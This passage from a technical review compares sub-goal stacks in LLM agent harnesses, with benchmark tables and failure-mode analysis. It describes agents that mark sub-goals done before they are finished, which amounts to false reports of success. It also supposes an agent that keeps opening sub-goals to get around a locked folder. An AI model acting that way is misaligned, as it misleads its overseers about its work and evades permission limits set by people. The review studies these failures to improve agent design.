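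$$\text{progress} = \begin{cases} \text{deviated} & \text{if the action was invalid or any condition is contradicted} \\ \text{completed} & \text{if the action was valid and every condition is supported} \\ \text{ongoing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent moves on only when progress is "completed". If it is "deviated", the software prompts the agent to correct its mistake.

### What sub-goals contribute by themselves

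Most of these systems combine sub-goals with memory, extra model calls or both, so their overall results do not show what the sub-goals contribute. AdMem, for example, solved 441 of 707 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, while an ordinary agent solved 388. But AdMem also learned from earlier tasks, and in the worst case it made about three times as many model calls per step.

The table compares ordinary agents with agents that use sub-goals but have no memory of earlier tasks. HiAgent is an older system that summarises each sub-goal once the agent finishes it. Its results come from tests by Zou and colleagues.

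| Sub-goal system | Model | Tasks | Ordinary agent (% solved) | With sub-goals (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAcTree without its memories | Qwen2.5-72B | 100 household tasks | 13 | 31 |
| ReAcTree without its memories | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 household tasks | 7 | 2 |
| AdMem without long-term memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 text adventures | 40 | 40 |
| ProLoop without progress checks or summaries | Qwen3-14B | 134 household tasks | 83.6 | 83.6 |
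| HiAgent | Qwen3-14B | 134 household tasks | 83.6 | 69.9 |
| HiAgent | GPT-5.6 | 134 household tasks | 87.1 | 89.3 |

Only the larger ReAcTree model improved much, from 13 to 31 per cent. That gain is too large to put down to chance, and it is the best evidence that nesting can help without added memory. But ReAcTree may have benefited from extra computation. On 19 tasks that both kinds of agent solved with a different 70-billion-parameter model and full memory, it averaged 75 decisions and the ordinary agent averaged 60. Both had the same limit on decisions, but nobody tested whether making the ordinary agent continue for longer would have closed the gap in performance.

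The smaller model did worse with the tree, although the drop from 7 to 2 per cent could be due to chance. Choi and colleagues think it struggled to follow the more complicated example in its prompt.

AdMem's stack and planning tools raised the agent's average progress through text adventures from 40 to 46 per cent, but did not help it finish more of them. The tools may also have made the long-term memory more useful. The agent finished 4 of the 20 adventures with that memory alone and 9 with the memory and tools together. These results come from single runs on very few tasks.

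No experiment removed JANUS's stack, so the stack's contribution is unknown. Zeng and colleagues kept the stack but stopped telling the summarising model what the finished work was for. On a test that mixes several tasks in one conversation, the score fell from 88.7 to 65.6 per cent, and the share of checked cases in which irrelevant chatter survived rose from 14 to 63 per cent. Telling the summariser the purpose probably helps it select what to keep. But each version ran only once, and the difference in scores could be chance (p = 0.11).

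Extra computation is a less likely explanation for Spine's gains, because Spine cost less to run. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed 19 of 98 software milestones, compared with 14 for ordinary Codex, and cost 32.4 per cent less. An agent that passed nested work to other agents completed 17 and cost almost four times as much as Spine. Xiang and colleagues also compared Spine with Context Folding, which allows only one level of sub-goals. Spine scored 14.8 per cent higher and cost 22.7 per cent less. This comparison comes closest to testing whether deeper nesting helps, but the two systems may differ in other ways, and a difference of a few milestones could be chance.

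### Popping at the wrong time

ProLoop's results suggest that deciding when a sub-goal is finished matters more than having sub-goals. Without progress checks or summaries, it did no better than an ordinary agent. Summaries alone raised its success rate from 83.6 to 85.1 per cent, and progress checks alone raised it to 92.5. With both, it solved 96.5 per cent of the tasks and used less than half as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

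Zou and colleagues also measured when agents moved on to the next sub-goal.

| When the agent moved on | Language model judges from the history (%) | ProLoop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the sub-goal was complete | 68.7 | 98.7 |
| Too late | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| Before it was complete | 16.1 | 0 |
| Never, although it was complete | 3.3 | 0 |

Popping a sub-goal before it is finished amounts to a false report of success. It can be worse than a false final report, because the agent then builds on work that does not exist and may lose the evidence that would expose the mistake. JANUS's instructions tell the agent to treat the system's own summaries of finished work as established fact, so a wrong conclusion in a summary may go unchallenged.

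Writing down the success conditions did not by itself prevent these errors. When a language model, rather than the trained classifier, judged whether ProLoop's conditions were met, the agent solved only 86.6 per cent of tasks. The classifier had the advantage of working in a simple text world, where a program could read the result of every action. A coding harness can check whether tests pass, but it has no simple way to check whether an agent has understood the cause of a bug.

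An exit condition may also never hold. A sub-goal such as "Understand the shop's code completely" gives an agent no point at which to stop, and an agent that can always imagine one more attempt may never decide that a sub-goal has failed. PRS procedures can include time limits. In the spacecraft system, one procedure checks a valve whose indicator disagrees with its switch, and waits until the two agree or ten seconds have passed. ReAcTree returns failure when an agent reaches the maximum number of decisions.

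A stack can also grow without end if each obstacle leads to another sub-goal. AdMem's limit of three levels prevents this, and *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets the same default limit for agents that start other agents. In *LCM* (2026), an agent that delegates to a single other agent must state which part of the work it will keep. If it would keep nothing, the system rejects the request and tells it to do the work directly. These rules limit depth, but an agent can still repeat itself indefinitely within one sub-goal unless its attempts are also limited.

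### Wrong sub-goals, lost details and goals that do not nest

An agent can finish every sub-goal and still fail if it has divided the task wrongly. Choi and colleagues examined 39 failures of ReAcTree with Qwen2.5-72B. Only four came from missing or incorrect sub-goals, but ReAcTree had no way to revise its sub-goals. *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting the remaining plan back into the model's context after each sub-goal and asking the model to revise it.

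An agent also needs another option when a correct sub-goal fails. ReAcTree can arrange sub-goals as a sequence, which stops at the first failure, or as a fallback, which tries alternatives until one succeeds. With only sequences allowed, the 72B model's success rate fell from 61 to 46 per cent. Adding fallbacks restored it to 61.

Summaries can leave out information that the goal beneath needs. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, an agent read a restaurant menu and later had to order from it. The version that summarised without being given the purpose kept little more than the menu's categories and then ordered a dish that was not on the menu. Hippocam reduces this risk by saving the original messages and giving the agent a tool to retrieve them. On a test of facts that change over a long text, removing that tool lowered accuracy from 41 to 27 per cent.

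Some goals do not nest. A cook waiting for water to boil should chop vegetables, but neither task is a sub-goal of the other. JANUS's stack cannot represent such parallel tasks, as its instructions state, so JANUS has to cover them with one broader purpose or open only the first. ReCAP handles some of these cases by letting the model reorder the remaining plan. It reports a 29 per cent gain on cooking tasks where the agent can do other work while it waits, close to its 32 per cent gain on tasks without waiting. PRS's suspended intentions are a more direct solution, because each can wait for its own condition while another proceeds.

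A strict stack can also keep an agent working on goals that no longer matter. If the shop owner cancels the repair while the agent is installing a compiler, the agent should drop all three goals at once. But if it can leave the top sub-goal only by succeeding or failing, it has to finish the installation first. Recording the reason for each sub-goal helps only if the agent or harness checks whether that reason still holds.

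### Which failures a stack can address

Stacks look most useful for stopping agents from quitting early because they mistake a finished sub-goal for the finished task. The harness can keep the run from ending while the original goal is still open, as OpenDev does with its to-do list. This will not help if the agent wrongly marks the original goal as achieved. None of the success rates above measures how often agents quit early.

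A stack can reduce thrashing if the agent switches plans because it has lost track of which one it was following. With a stack, the agent has to finish a repair, or record why the repair failed, before trying another. If the conditions for failure are too easy to meet, the agent can switch just as often by declaring each repair a failure. If they are too hard to meet, the agent may stick to a bad repair, much as the reminders in Claude Code kept later models on outdated lists.

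The case for sub-goal stacks as a remedy for loops is weaker. A limit on attempts can end a loop within a sub-goal, and a summary can list what has already failed. But a summary that omits a call can cause the agent to repeat it, as happened after compression in *DeLoop*. Seven of the 39 ReAcTree failures involved repeating irrelevant actions, searching the same room again or revisiting places unnecessarily, even though each agent had a single sub-goal.

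Over-persistence depends largely on how the system treats setbacks. A clear failure condition gives the agent permission to stop, which seemed to help some models in ImpasseBench. But under JANUS's instructions, a setback does not end a purpose, and the recovery should become a new sub-goal. This is sensible when a package is missing. If a folder is locked, however, the agent could open a new sub-goal for every way around the lock, unless the repair's failure condition mentions permissions that only an administrator can give.

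A stack cannot supply a missing skill, because it records which step comes next and not how to do it. Twelve of the 39 ReAcTree failures occurred while agents were carrying out their sub-goals, for example because they confused one object with another. Dividing a task can make a step feasible for a model by making it smaller or giving it a cleaner context, but the model still has to carry it out. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how easy it is to credit the wrong part of a system. With this model, ReAcTree solved 2 per cent of tasks without memories and 37 per cent with both a shared record of object locations and examples of earlier work. The examples came mostly from successful runs by a model ten times as large, so much of the added skill probably came from that model.
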